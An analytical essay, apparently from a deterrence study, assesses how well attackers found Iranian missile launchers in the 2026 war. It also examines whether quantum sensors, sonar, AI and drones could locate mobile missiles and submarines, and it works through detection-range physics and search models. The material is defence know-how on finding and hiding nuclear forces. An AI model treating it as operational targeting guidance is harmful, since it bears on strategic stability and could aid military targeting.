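The highest and lowest estimates of the damage could both be honest. Suppose Iran started with 450 launchers and Israel counted 300, or 67%, as destroyed. If 165 of those were decoys, wrecks hit twice, or launchers that crews later dug out or repaired, Iran would have lost only 135 and kept 315, or 70%. More than half of the reported kills would have to be mistaken or temporary, a smaller error than in 1991.

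The number of missiles is just as uncertain. Israel estimated that Iran had close to 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war. Iran had fired at least 1,850 by mid-April, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*, which would leave 650 at most. But in May, US intelligence believed that Iran still had about 70% of its prewar stockpile, or 1,750 if it had started with 2,500. The missiles fired and left would then total 3,600, without counting any that the bombing destroyed. The American figure includes some cruise missiles, and Iran assembled new missiles during the war, but the prewar estimate was probably also too low.

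Later reports have not resolved this. In November The Wall Street Journal reported a US estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, but the intelligence agencies had little confidence in it, according to Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* quotes Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, who said such work "can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". An attacker whose estimate spans 1,000 missiles cannot know when it has destroyed them all.

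It is also unclear how hard the United States tried. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) reports that US Central Command said it had struck more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, while the White House put the number of ballistic missile targets at more than 450. That would be about 3.5% of the total, though nobody outside the military knows whether a base with six entrances counts as one target or six. As secretaryrofdefenserock points out, the CIA's 75% figure could mean that the attackers made little effort against mobile launchers, or that they tried hard and got the same result as in 1991.

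### Fewer launches from surviving launchers

Iranian fire fell by a much larger percentage than any estimate of the decline in Iran's launcher force. The United States said launches dropped by almost 90% in the first four days. Iran fired as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and seven on the following Thursday, a drop of 96%. In early April the Pentagon still put the reduction in missile and drone attacks at 90%.

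The destruction of launchers explains only part of the decline in Iran's launch rate. If half the launchers were intact when the rate had fallen to 10% of its original level, each was firing about a fifth as often as at the start. If 70% were intact, each was firing about a seventh as often. Crews were trapped underground, waiting for the drones to leave, or taking longer to set up. Iran may also have chosen to save missiles, and its first-day barrage was probably larger than it meant to sustain.

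Suppression of this kind is valuable in a conventional war, because missile defences work better against small salvos, but it is far less useful against nuclear weapons. Seven nuclear missiles would have devastated the Emirates, and a nuclear crew that stays in its tunnel for a week can still retaliate when it comes out.

### How far does the evidence apply to nuclear forces?

The United States and Israel had about 40 days before the April ceasefire. If Iran lost 30% of its launchers in that time, it lost an average of just under 1% of its remaining launchers per day. If it lost two-thirds, the rate was about 2.7%, and 97 out of 100 launchers would survive the first day. A disarming strike would have to destroy nearly all of them within an hour or so. This comparison somewhat understates what a nuclear attacker could do, because the Americans and Israelis spread their strikes over thousands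 of other targets, while a nuclear attacker would hit every launcher it could locate at once.

Iran's crews also had to expose themselves repeatedly, while a nuclear launcher may need to fire only once. The crews drove out, fired, hid, reloaded and drove out again, and each launch showed the satellites where they were.

In other ways, Iran was an unusually hard case for the attackers. It is about 14 times the size of North Korea and very mountainous. After the 2025 war it gave provincial commanders more power to act on their own, dispersed its launchers and moved them between sites. The Pentagon was also holding back some of its bunker-busting bombs for possible wars with North Korea and China. Above all, the attackers used conventional weapons. A nuclear strike on a missile base could destroy or bury much of what conventional bombs only sealed in for a few weeks, and crews would find it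 much harder to dig the launchers out of a radioactive crater.

The war offers little evidence that dispersed launchers are now easy to find, but it suggests that launchers kept in a few large bases are in danger.

### Lessons for North Korea and China

The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers North Korea's air defences as bad as Iran's or worse. It argues that because waiting out an attack in mountain bases failed for Iran in 2025, North Korean leaders could easily conclude that they should disperse their launchers early in a crisis and make sure they fire first. They have been building large numbers of launchers anyway, and in 2024 the army received 250 for short-range missiles alone.

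*Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces*, published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, is more cautious. Dispersed and camouflaged launchers have historically survived well even when the enemy controlled the air. Outsiders also do not know how many of Iran's launchers were in tunnels and how many were in the field when the attacks began. 38 North expects North Korea to consider more decoys, more launchers and many small bunkers in place of a few large ones.

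It also predicts that North Korea will watch for American military build-ups, since the one before the 2026 war took about a month. A build-up that long would give Kim Jong Un time to move launchers into the field, although Washington or Seoul might see the move as preparation for an attack. North Korea could also suffer losses like Iran's and still have a deterrent, because even a few surviving nuclear missiles could reach South Korea, Japan or the United States.

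The Foreign Policy Research Institute says a campaign like Israel's "seems infeasible" in China. CSIS instead uses a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020 to estimate how many Chinese mobile intercontinental missiles would survive an American counterforce strike. In the model, very few would survive a strike in peacetime, with the launchers in garrison. In the 2030s, with a larger force on high alert, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

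Those results depend on the chances of detection that the model assumes, which the wars with Iran did not measure. CSIS itself says the United States could not count on controlling the air over China, and drones need that control to wait for a launcher to appear. An attack would also use up too many of the warheads that Washington needs to deter Russia. CSIS calls such a strike very difficult despite Israel's success in 2025, which it measures by Israel's own count of destroyed launchers. American intelligence contradicted claims of this kind a year later.

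## What can quantum sensors detect, and from how far away?

Rock and seawater block light and radar, which is why militaries hide launchers in tunnels and keep submarines submerged. Magnetic fields and gravity pass through rock and seawater. Quantum sensors can measure these fields very precisely, so some writers expect them to expose weapons that satellites cannot find. The range at which they could do this depends on how quickly the target's field weakens with distance and how well it stands out from other fields nearby.

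### How a magnetometer turns a field into a frequency

The Earth's magnetic field is about 50,000 nanotesla (nT, billionths of a tesla). A picotesla (pT) is a thousandth of a nanotesla, and a femtotesla (fT) is a thousandth of a picotesla.

An atomic magnetometer contains a small cell of gas, often rubidium, caesium or helium. Each atom acts as a tiny spinning magnet. A laser lines up the spins, and the surrounding magnetic field then makes them precess, or wobble around the field's direction like a tilted top, at a rate proportional to the field's strength. As the spins wobble, the atoms absorb more and then less of a light beam shining through the cell, so a detector behind the cell records a flicker at the same rate. The frequency of the flicker gives the strength of the field.

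The spins of the atoms in a helium magnetometer precess about 28 times per second for each nanotesla of magnetic field, or 1.4 million times per second in the Earth's field. A submarine that added 10 picotesla (0.01 nanotesla) would change this rate by about a quarter of a cycle per second, or one part in five million.

A diamond magnetometer measures magnetic fields using defects in the crystal in which a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. Green laser light puts the defect's electrons into a known state and makes the defect glow red. Microwaves dim the glow when their frequency matches the gap between two of the electrons' energy levels, at about 2.87 billion cycles per second. A magnetic field splits this frequency into two, which move apart by 56 cycles per second for each nanotesla along the defect's axis. The instrument sweeps the microwave frequency, finds the two dips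 in brightness, and calculates the field from the distance between them. The crystal holds the defects at fixed angles, so one diamond can measure the field's direction as well as its strength.

Navies already use quantum magnetometers. The US Navy has ordered a helium magnetometer, the MAD-XR, for its submarine-hunting helicopters. The device's Canadian maker, CAE, advertises a range of 1,200 metres but does not specify the target.

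### The range law

Far from a submarine, its field resembles that of a bar magnet. To the side of the magnet, the strength is

B = μ₀m / 4πr³

where r is the distance, m is the magnetic moment (the strength of the magnet, in ampere square metres, A·m²), and μ₀/4π is 10⁻⁷ in standard units. Rearranging this gives the greatest distance at which a searcher could recognise a field of strength B:

r = (μ₀m / 4πB)^(1/3)

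For a magnetic moment of 100,000 A·m² and a detection threshold of 10 pT, the range is 1,000 metres. A sensor ten times more sensitive would extend it to only about 2.2 km, and one ten thousand times more sensitive to about 22 km, because range grows with the cube root of sensitivity. Along the magnet's axis the field is twice as strong, but that adds only 26% to the range.

The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, and a large submarine could have a much greater moment. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at MIT, modelled the new American Columbia-class submarine as a steel ellipsoid 171 metres long. In this model, the Earth's field magnetises the steel, giving the submarine a moment of 1.65 million A·m² along the hull and about 1.8 million in total. The table applies the formula to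 both moments.

| Weakest field the searcher can recognise | Range for 100,000 A·m² | Range for 1.8 million A·m² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pT (1 nT) | 0.2 km | 0.6 km |
| 100 pT | 0.5 km | 1.2 km |
| 10 pT | 1.0 km | 2.6 km |
| 1 pT | 2.2 km | 5.6 km |
| 1 fT | 22 km | 56 km |

The bar-magnet formula is only a rough guide within about 500 metres of a hull this long. The range also includes the submarine's depth and the aircraft's altitude. An aircraft flying 300 metres above the sea is 600 metres from a submarine 300 metres deep, even when directly overhead.

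Rand (2023), in the University of Maryland doctoral dissertation *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not*, estimated much shorter ranges for the same class of submarine, about 200 metres for helium and diamond sensors with a sensitivity of 1 pT. Rand assumed that the navy has suppressed 99% of the submarine's magnetic field and that the signal must be ten times the sensor's limit to avoid false alarms. Together, these assumptions mean that the unsuppressed field would have to be 1,000 times stronger for detection at a given distance. Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, they reduce the range tenfold.

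Nobody outside the navies knows whether 99% is realistic. Deperming, a treatment in port, removes most of the steel's permanent magnetism for some months. But the magnetism in Coy's model is temporary and reappears whenever the steel is in the Earth's field. Onboard electric coils can reduce it by creating an opposing field, as can a less magnetic hull, such as the titanium hulls of some Soviet submarines. The captain can also minimize the hull's magnetic moment by steering across the Earth's field.

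### Why noise usually sets the limit

These ranges assume that the searcher can tell a submarine's field from everything else that changes the reading. The Sun's radiation drives electric currents in the upper atmosphere that shift the Earth's field by tens of nanotesla (nT) on an ordinary day, and charged particles from the Sun can shift it by hundreds in a magnetic storm. Magnetic rocks add permanent irregularities. The land survey in *Spatial dealiasing of classical geomagnetic survey data* (2026) includes an anomaly of more than 600 nT. Salt water conducts electricity, so waves and tides moving through the Earth's field generate electric currents, which create their own magnetic fields. Rand puts the changing part of the sea's background at 1 to 100 nT. The aircraft carrying the sensor adds the magnetism of its engines, wiring and metal frame.

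Coy first calculates an upper limit that ignores this noise. A superconducting magnetometer that can detect 100 fT, like those in hospital brain scanners, would in theory detect the submarine from about 10 km. But in a ship-detection study that Coy cites, an airborne sensor's readings still fluctuated randomly by about 10 pT after processing. With that much noise, and Coy's figure for the submarine's magnetic moment, the range falls to about 2.6 km. Requiring a signal ten times the noise reduces it to 1.2 km, the same distance CAE advertises.

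When the background noise is 10 pT, a better sensor helps little by itself. Independent noise sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a sensor with 1 pT of its own noise has a total of 10.05 pT. Cutting the sensor's own noise a thousandfold lowers the total to 10.00 pT, which extends a 1 km detection range by less than two metres.

Most magnetometers also measure only the field's total strength. If a submarine adds 1 nT at right angles to the Earth's 50,000 nT, the total rises by only 0.01 pT. An aircraft's sensor can therefore record almost nothing even when the submarine's field is strong enough that it should be easy to detect. Measuring direction as well avoids this problem but makes the sensor extremely sensitive to tilting. A tilt of one thousandth of a degree can look like a change of almost 0.9 nT.

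Searchers can remove some of the noise by mapping the rocks in advance and recording the Sun's effects at a fixed station. They can also subtract one sensor's readings from another's, which cancels any background they share. *Remote Detection Optical Magnetometry* (2023) recommends matching the distance between the two measurements to the size of the source. In its example, the submarine is 100 metres long, the aircraft's dimensions are about a metre, and the seabed features are about a kilometre across, so a suitable spacing helps to separate their signals.

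Subtracting one sensor's reading from the other's also removes most of the submarine's signal. With sensors 10 metres apart and a submarine 1 km away, it leaves only about 3% of the signal, or 0.3 pT out of 10 pT, so greater sensitivity helps here. Coy did not analyse signal processing in detail and suggests that machine learning could extend the range further. But the signal still weakens with the cube of distance, so gains in range are limited. Rand cites work in which entangling cold-atom sensors (linking their quantum states) could reduce background noise by about 25%, which would extend the range by only 10%.

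### What the field tests measured

In April 2025 a team at China's main state space contractor published a test of a rubidium magnetometer hanging from a drone on a 20-metre cable. According to The Star's *China unveils drone-mounted quantum device for submarine detection in South China Sea*, the drone surveyed a grid of 400 by 300 metres off Weihai, in northern China. The sensor was designed for a sensitivity of 8 pT (0.008 nT), but its accuracy in the field was 2.517 nT before correction and 0.849 nT afterwards. Even the corrected figure was about a hundred times worse than the design figure. Two surveys of the grid produced maps with a correlation of 99.8%.

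A submarine with a magnetic moment of 100,000 A·m² would be detectable at about 1,080 metres with a threshold of 8 pT, and at about 230 metres with a threshold of 0.849 nT. The 230-metre estimate may be too pessimistic, because the 0.849 nT threshold is the map accuracy, which includes slow drift and errors in the drone's position, while a submarine would cause a brief, distinctive change. The Star reports no test against a submarine. The statement that such sensitivity could also reveal a submarine's wake comes from earlier studies.

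The Chinese sensor is valuable mainly because it is cheap and works at any angle to the Earth's magnetic field. Older types lose their signal at certain angles, which is a particular problem in the South China Sea, where the field is nearly horizontal. The published trial took place much farther north, so it did not test the sensor in those conditions.

Fixed sensors avoid magnetic interference from an aircraft. In *Quantifying the Advantage of Vector over Scalar Magnetic Sensor Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a network on the floor of a shallow bay, 24 metres down. The target was a small surface vessel with a magnetic moment of 600 A·m², moving at 11 knots. In the densest version, 288 sensors covered 3.5 by 3 km. With noise of 160 pT, sensors that measured only the magnetic field's strength lost the target in 21% of the simulations, while sensors that also measured its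 direction never lost it. With 72 sensors, the strength-only network lost the target in 84.7% of the simulations, and the network that also measured direction lost it in 0.3%.

This is a strong argument for measuring direction, which diamond sensors can do. But the simulation assumed the same noise for both types of sensor, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that direction-measuring sensors are difficult to place accurately underwater. The distances were also very short. A submarine with a moment of 100,000 A·m² would be about as easy to detect from 132 metres as the small vessel was from 24 metres. A magnetic network is therefore better suited to a harbour entrance or a shallow strait than to the deep ocean.

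Field studies published in 2026 tested quantum magnetometers for purposes other than detecting submarines. The land survey with the 600 nT anomaly used a wearable sensor that took about 90 readings a second, so it could produce finer maps than slower instruments can. *Field validation of GNSS-independent positioning enhancement using a wearable ultra-stable quantum magnetometer* (2026) tested a similar sensor for finding a position without satellites. These tests suggest that the instruments are becoming portable and reliable, but not that they can detect a submarine from farther away.

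### Measuring gravity with falling atoms

A cold-atom gravity sensor measures how fast atoms fall. *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that fits in a minivan. Lasers cool a cloud of rubidium atoms to about three millionths of a degree above absolute zero and toss it upward at 2 metres per second. While the atoms rise and fall, the instrument fires three laser pulses at them, 150 milliseconds apart. In quantum mechanics an atom also behaves as a wave. The first pulse splits each wave into two paths, the second turns the paths back towards each other, and the third recombines them.

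Gravity changes where the atoms are when each pulse arrives. This shifts the two waves relative to each other by

φ = kgT²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the time between pulses, and k depends on the laser's wavelength. In this instrument, φ is about 565,000 wave cycles, so even a minute change in gravity produces a measurable shift. Doubling T would quadruple the shift, but the atoms would need four times the height to fly in, so sensitive instruments tend to be large.

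The minivan's instrument measures the difference in gravity between two atom clouds half a metre apart. This gravity gradient is expressed in eötvös (E), where 1 E is a billionth of a metre per second squared per metre of separation. Vibrations affect both clouds alike and mostly cancel. In May 2025 the team drove along a 16-metre line above a basement room and an underground water tank. The gradient changed by about 414 E, and the team could distinguish the room from the tank in the readings, which had not been possible with an ordinary gravity meter. The researchers estimated the water's depth at 1.81 metres and later measured it at 1.85 metres.

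The roofs of the chambers were only 0.4 to 0.6 metres underground, though. By Newton's law of gravitation, an empty tunnel 10 metres wide under 100 metres of rock would change the gradient directly above it by about 3 E, or only about 0.03 E for an aircraft 1 km above the tunnel. Both signals are smaller than the average difference of 14.6 E that Zhang and colleagues found between their two surveys at the same points. A light wind rocked the van enough to interrupt measurements, and levelling the instrument took up to five minutes at some stops. This kind of sensor could help an on-site inspector look for hidden rooms, but it could not search a hostile country's mountains from orbit.

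Submarines are even harder to detect by their gravity. A submerged submarine has the same average density as the water it displaces, so from a distance its gravity is almost the same as that water's. A small difference remains because the reactor and machinery are denser than the air-filled spaces, but it fades very quickly with distance. Veryaskin and Tobar (2021), in *Can Traditional Terrestrial Applications of Gravity Gradiometry Rely Upon Quantum Technologies?*, conclude that nothing would be detectable beyond a few submarine lengths.

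Rand reports that a large gravity sensor, which exists only as a theoretical design, might detect a submarine from about 200 metres. American submarines can operate at 240 metres or deeper, so even a sensor floating directly overhead might miss one. Gravity sensors also need time to average out noise, but a submarine moving at 20 knots travels its own length in about 17 seconds. Gravity detection would be difficult to counter if it worked, because navies can suppress a submarine's magnetic field but not its mass. However, the sensors would have to become vastly more sensitive to be useful beyond very short distances.

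### Quantum radar against bombers

Stealth bombers avoid detection by reflecting very little radar energy back to the receiver. In the most studied design, a quantum radar creates pairs of entangled photons, sends one of each pair towards the target and keeps the other. It then compares any returning photons with the ones it kept. The trip destroys the entanglement, but enough correlation may remain to distinguish a true echo from background noise.

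The method works with very faint signals, while an ordinary radar can transmit more power. A microwave photon carries so little energy that a one-joule pulse at a common radar frequency contains more than 10²³ of them. The echo from an aircraft weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back, so even a quantum technique that made a radar four times as sensitive would extend its range by only 41%. The radar would also have to store the photons it kept until the echo returned, which takes a millisecond for an aircraft 150 km away.

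*The Impact of Quantum Sensing on Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a survey of the literature, includes a claim that quantum measurements could track the American B-2 bomber from several hundred to several thousand kilometres away. It also cites Höijer and colleagues, who doubt that the method will generally outperform conventional radar. The survey estimates that quantum radar is at level 3 on the nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning researchers have shown parts of it in the laboratory. None of the experiments it describes detected a stealth aircraft at long range. Infrared sensors and better conventional radars are a more immediate concern for bomber crews than quantum radar.

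### Help for the hider

A submarine or launcher can navigate without satellites by using inertial navigation, which measures its acceleration and rotation to calculate how far it has travelled. This sends out no signal, and an enemy cannot jam it, but its errors build up. In a simple model, a gyroscope that drifts by 0.001 degrees an hour adds about 110 metres of position error each hour, or 80 km over a 30-day patrol. Reducing the drift tenfold would reduce the error to 8 km. The range of a magnetic search grows only with the cube root of sensitivity, so a tenfold improvement helps navigation more than magnetic search.

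Better clocks help navigation because the computer must time each acceleration exactly. They also keep coded radio links synchronised when the crew has no satellite time signal. With accurate navigation and synchronised links, a submarine could go longer without raising an antenna, and a launcher could keep working when an enemy jammed satellite signals. Earlier reports from Iran showed that launch crews needed extra time for calculations at unprepared sites. They might need less if they always had the launcher's exact position.

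Quantum devices do not yet have a clear lead in inertial navigation. *Sensibility about Sensing* (Rand, 2024) compared gyroscopes and found that conventional ring lasers matched or outperformed cold-atom devices, which were also large and slow. Atoms do not wear out as mechanical parts do, so the main advantage of cold-atom devices may eventually be stability over long patrols.

Magnetic maps can also be used to correct accumulated errors. A submarine's crew can work out their position from the same magnetic irregularities in the seabed that hide the submarine from a searcher. *Distributed Quantum Magnetic Sensing for Infrastructure-free Geo-localization* (2025) simulated diamond sensors at four American sites, using a government map of magnetic anomalies, and obtained precise positions. The wearable-magnetometer study cites a 2025 trial by Muradoglu and colleagues in which quantum magnetometers,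 used in the air and on the ground, gave more accurate positions than a high-grade inertial system.

Magnetometers might also replace the sonar device that many vessels use to measure speed by bouncing sound off the seabed. *Can An Array of Magnetometers Replace a DVL* (2026) studies the theoretical limits of this idea. As the vessel moves, sensors at the back pass through the same magnetic pattern as those at the front, and the delay gives the vessel's speed. The method is attractive for submarines because it makes no sound.

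Quantum navigation could make an attacker's missiles more accurate, which would mainly threaten silos. In the near term, though, quantum sensors are more practical for helping hidden forces navigate than for helping an adversary find them.

### A breakout or hype?

In April 2026 an American airman spent about two days hiding in southern Iran before US forces rescued him. The New York Post reported that the CIA had found him with "Ghost Murmur", a tool that used quantum magnetometers and AI to detect his heartbeat from far away. According to *Ghost Murmur* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said the airman had been invisible to the enemy "but not to the CIA". President Trump said US personnel had seen something moving from as far as 40 miles away. UW–Madison Physics' *Thad Walker discusses plausibility of a quantum sensor finding downed airman* links to a later New York Post story whose web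 address states that Trump confirmed the tool's importance.

The story of the heartbeat detector is almost certainly false, because the heart's magnetic field is far too weak at long range. Physicists interviewed for Scientific American's *Is the 'Ghost Murmur' quantum device possible?* said that the field is barely detectable 10 cm from its source. By the range law, it would be a trillion times weaker at 1 km, which is 10,000 times farther away. Even if the field at 10 cm were a generous 100 pT, at 1 km it would be about a million times below the limit of the most sensitive laboratory magnetometers. AI cannot recover a signal that the sensor has not recorded. The rescue was real, but the airman carried a survival beacon, which is a far more likely explanation of how he was found.

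A submarine's magnetic moment is much larger than a heart's, so claims about submarines deserve more attention. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, an essay by two US Air Force officers and an energy-policy scholar, says quantum sensing is "primed for a breakout" and that the first country to use it militarily will eliminate the advantage of submarines and stealth aircraft. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) says more tentatively that quantum sensors could "potentially" cancel submarines' stealth. Neither source gives a detection range.

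The CSIS essay cites Royal Navy tests of quantum magnetometers against small submerged objects, Chinese seabed sensors, and a 2025 US defence intelligence assessment that China and Russia are investing in quantum magnetometers, gravity sensors and navigation. This official evidence shows interest in the devices but does not show that they can find a missile submarine. The essay acknowledges that most prototypes are too fragile for combat and that readers should be sceptical of claims about quantum radar. In the near term, it forecasts better navigation and better clues about where to search, which is much more modest than its opening.

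Rand's comparison of magnetometers gives less reason to expect a breakout. Diamond sensors are about as sensitive as the helium type that navies already use, and cold-atom sensors are about a hundred times less sensitive. The two most sensitive types are older designs. One needs extreme cold, and the other works only over a very narrow range of field strengths. The 2023 dissertation forecasts gradual improvements over the following ten years, and Rand adds that expectations have exceeded what the technology can do, partly for social reasons. Developers gain funding from bold promises, military buyers fear being left behind, and few independent experts have both the knowledge and the access to check the claims.

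Rand's ranges depend heavily on the assumed 99% suppression. Rand also relied on public information, so secret sensors might perform better, but the cube law applies to them too. To extend a 1 km range to 10 km, a navy would have to reduce both the sensor's noise and the background noise a thousandfold. The strongest part of the CSIS argument is its case for using machine learning to compare a weak magnetic signal with sonar and other data. A magnetometer with a range of 1 km is of little use for searching an ocean, but it can confirm the presence of a submarine that sonar has already detected nearby.

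## Could AI, drones and sensor networks find missile submarines?

An aircraft that flies at 300 km/h and detects any submarine within 2 km on either side searches 1,200 square kilometres of sea an hour. At that rate, covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres once would take more than 8,300 hours, or nearly a year of continuous flying. A magnetometer with a range of 1 km would double that time.

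A hundred aircraft flying day and night could do it in three and a half days. In that time, a submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) could travel 770 km, perhaps into a strip that an aircraft had already searched. If the submarine moves unpredictably, the chance of detecting it is roughly

1 − e^(−wvt/A)

where w is the width of the strip, v is the aircraft's speed, t is the total flying time and A is the area. After 8,300 hours the chance is 63%, not 100%. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that reaching 95% takes about three times as long as a single sweep, and 99% more than four times.

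Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, applies the same reasoning to smaller areas. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected seas close to home, called bastions, which cover roughly 3 million square kilometres for each country. In one example, ten American attack submarines search a bastion for five missile submarines. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km. The American crews also know which part of the bastion each missile submarine patrols, and two attack submarines search each part. One full sweep takes 63 days. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five missile submarines is about 10%. It takes about 180 days to reach a 95% chance of finding each one, and the chance of having found all five is then 77%.

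These assumptions favour the hunters, because there are no false alarms and nobody tries to stop them. If each hunter met a false contact after every ten hours of searching and took ten hours to investigate it, the search would take twice as long. American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, so finding them would take about ten times longer still.

### How far can sonar hear?

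Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies still rely mainly on sonar to find submarines. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones (hydrophones) to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener, but it gives only the direction of the sound, so the listener has to change position to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance and works even against a silent submarine. However, the submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the echo.

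Multistatic sonar reduces this problem by placing the receivers away from the transmitter. The submarine's crew can hear where the pulse comes from, but the receivers make no sound.

Quieter submarines have shortened the range of passive sonar. Where sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of distance, so a submarine that makes a hundredth of the noise can be heard from only a tenth of the distance. Stefanick cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as an example of how hard it is for nuclear-powered submarines to detect each other.

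In 2021 Chinese researchers estimated how far away two American systems could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, a main route from China's coastal seas to the Pacific. The systems were a hydrophone array towed behind a ship and a much longer array on the seabed. Broadband listening measures noise across many frequencies, while narrowband listening looks for the steady tones of machinery. The table gives the results as Stefanick reports them.

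| System | Method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed array | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed array | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

These ranges are predictions from a model of how sound travels, not measurements of real submarines. They vary so much partly because conditions in the sea vary. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan Island, a small change in direction can change sound loss by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000.

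### The Cold War record

During the Cold War, Soviet missile submarines were much easier to find than American ones. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that the United States tracked them far more successfully than most civilian analysts believed. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The US Navy listened for them with a network of seabed hydrophones called SOSUS.

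SOSUS used a layer of the ocean called the deep sound channel. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the depth where they travel slowest, so they can stay in that layer for hundreds of miles with little loss of clarity.

SOSUS gave aircraft and attack submarines an area to search, but not an exact position. An attack submarine could then follow a Soviet boat, sometimes for its whole patrol. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were trailing.

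In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from seas close to home. These seas, known as bastions, were too shallow for the deep sound channel, and the Soviet navy could defend them. The Americans responded by towing long arrays closer to the bastions, developing temporary seabed sensors, and following Soviet submarines from port. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables, which revealed the timing and tactics of patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and "know exactly where they were".

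Much of the evidence is still secret, and Long and Green take no position on whether a US first strike would have worked. A 1972 CIA assessment, cited by Stefanick, judged that the Soviet navy probably saw trailing Western missile submarines as "risky and unworkable".

The American advantage has since shrunk. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but 50 in 2022. An American general said in 2021 that Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. Public evidence about Chinese missile submarines is contradictory, though most of it suggests they are noisier. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the lead in quietness that made routine trailing possible.

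### What could AI add?

AI could help pick out a submarine's faint sound from background noise. The published tests described here used ships or marine animals, and their results depended heavily on recording conditions. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) describes a small neural network that classified ships with 99.1% accuracy on a standard set of recordings. Its developers suspected this score was too high because similar pieces of one recording may have appeared in both the training data and the test. According to *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025), accuracy falls by double digits when the distance to the ship or the shape of the seabed changes.

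A larger model does not necessarily solve this. Jean-Labadye, Farrugia and colleagues (2026), in *Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?*, tested four AI models on underwater recordings from the Kerguelen Plateau in the southern Indian Ocean. How strong the sound was relative to the background affected the results more than the choice of model, and precision was low throughout. *ONCship* (2026), which describes a large collection of ship recordings, argues that a larger model cannot make up for training data that covers too few acoustic conditions.

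Navies have recordings that these researchers lack, so the navies' software may be much better. But Stefanick finds that published methods for detecting submarines also get worse when the signal is weak. The most successful of these methods combine neural networks with knowledge of how sound behaves in the ocean.

As in missile warning, software that combines raw data from many sensors could reveal a target that no single sensor could detect. In *track-before-detect*, a computer searches this data for a faint signal that moves as a submarine would. If the noise in each sample is independent, averaging 100 samples makes a steady signal stand out ten times as clearly. But noise from one storm or shipping lane affects many sensors at once, which makes averaging less effective. Sending raw data from remote waters also takes a lot of communication capacity. Stefanick adds that tracking software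 can fail above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power.

Predicting a submarine's route could save even more time. If software correctly narrowed the search from 10 million square kilometres to 1 million, the aircraft would need about 830 hours for one sweep instead of 8,300. The cable taps gave American analysts similar help during the Cold War. But a captain can make prediction harder by choosing routes at random, and public evidence that AI can predict the routes of missile submarines is hard to find.

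AI could also coordinate underwater drones. Stefanick considers a relay in which each drone follows a submarine and hands over to another drone when it runs low on energy. If drones could signal over 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres with one drone every 10 km would take 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and under repair. Doubling the signalling range would reduce the grid to 25,000 drones, but the submarine would hear the louder signals more easily.

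Energy also limits how far a drone can travel. Researchers at a Chinese naval academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power system could travel for about 12 days at 9.3 km/h, covering 2,780 km. At 19 km/h, it would run out of energy after about 29 hours and 560 km. Better software could plan the handovers more efficiently, but it would not remove this limit.

### Wakes, heat and lasers

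A submarine also disturbs the water as it moves. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast-moving submarine makes surface waves 0.1 to 0.2 metres high. Radar satellites might detect these in their most detailed mode, but only if operators already knew where to look, because resolution is about ten times worse when a satellite scans a large area. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, would make no detectable surface waves. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and deep, so this method is more likely to expose an attack submarine moving fast through shallow water.

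Wakes can also change the sea's surface temperature. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge*, collected 161,485 infrared images of wakes from small underwater vehicles over three years. The top layer of the sea, less than a millimetre thick, is often cooler than the water beneath it. A passing vehicle pushes warmer water upwards, which can leave a trail about 42 times the vehicle's length for several minutes.

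In 93.4% of the examples, the signal was weaker than the background. Individual swirls in the wake looked statistically the same as those made by the wind, and standard detection software failed. Only the wake's overall shape, which followed the vehicle's path, distinguished it. Software designed to detect such paths might do better, but the study did not test large submarines at patrol depth.

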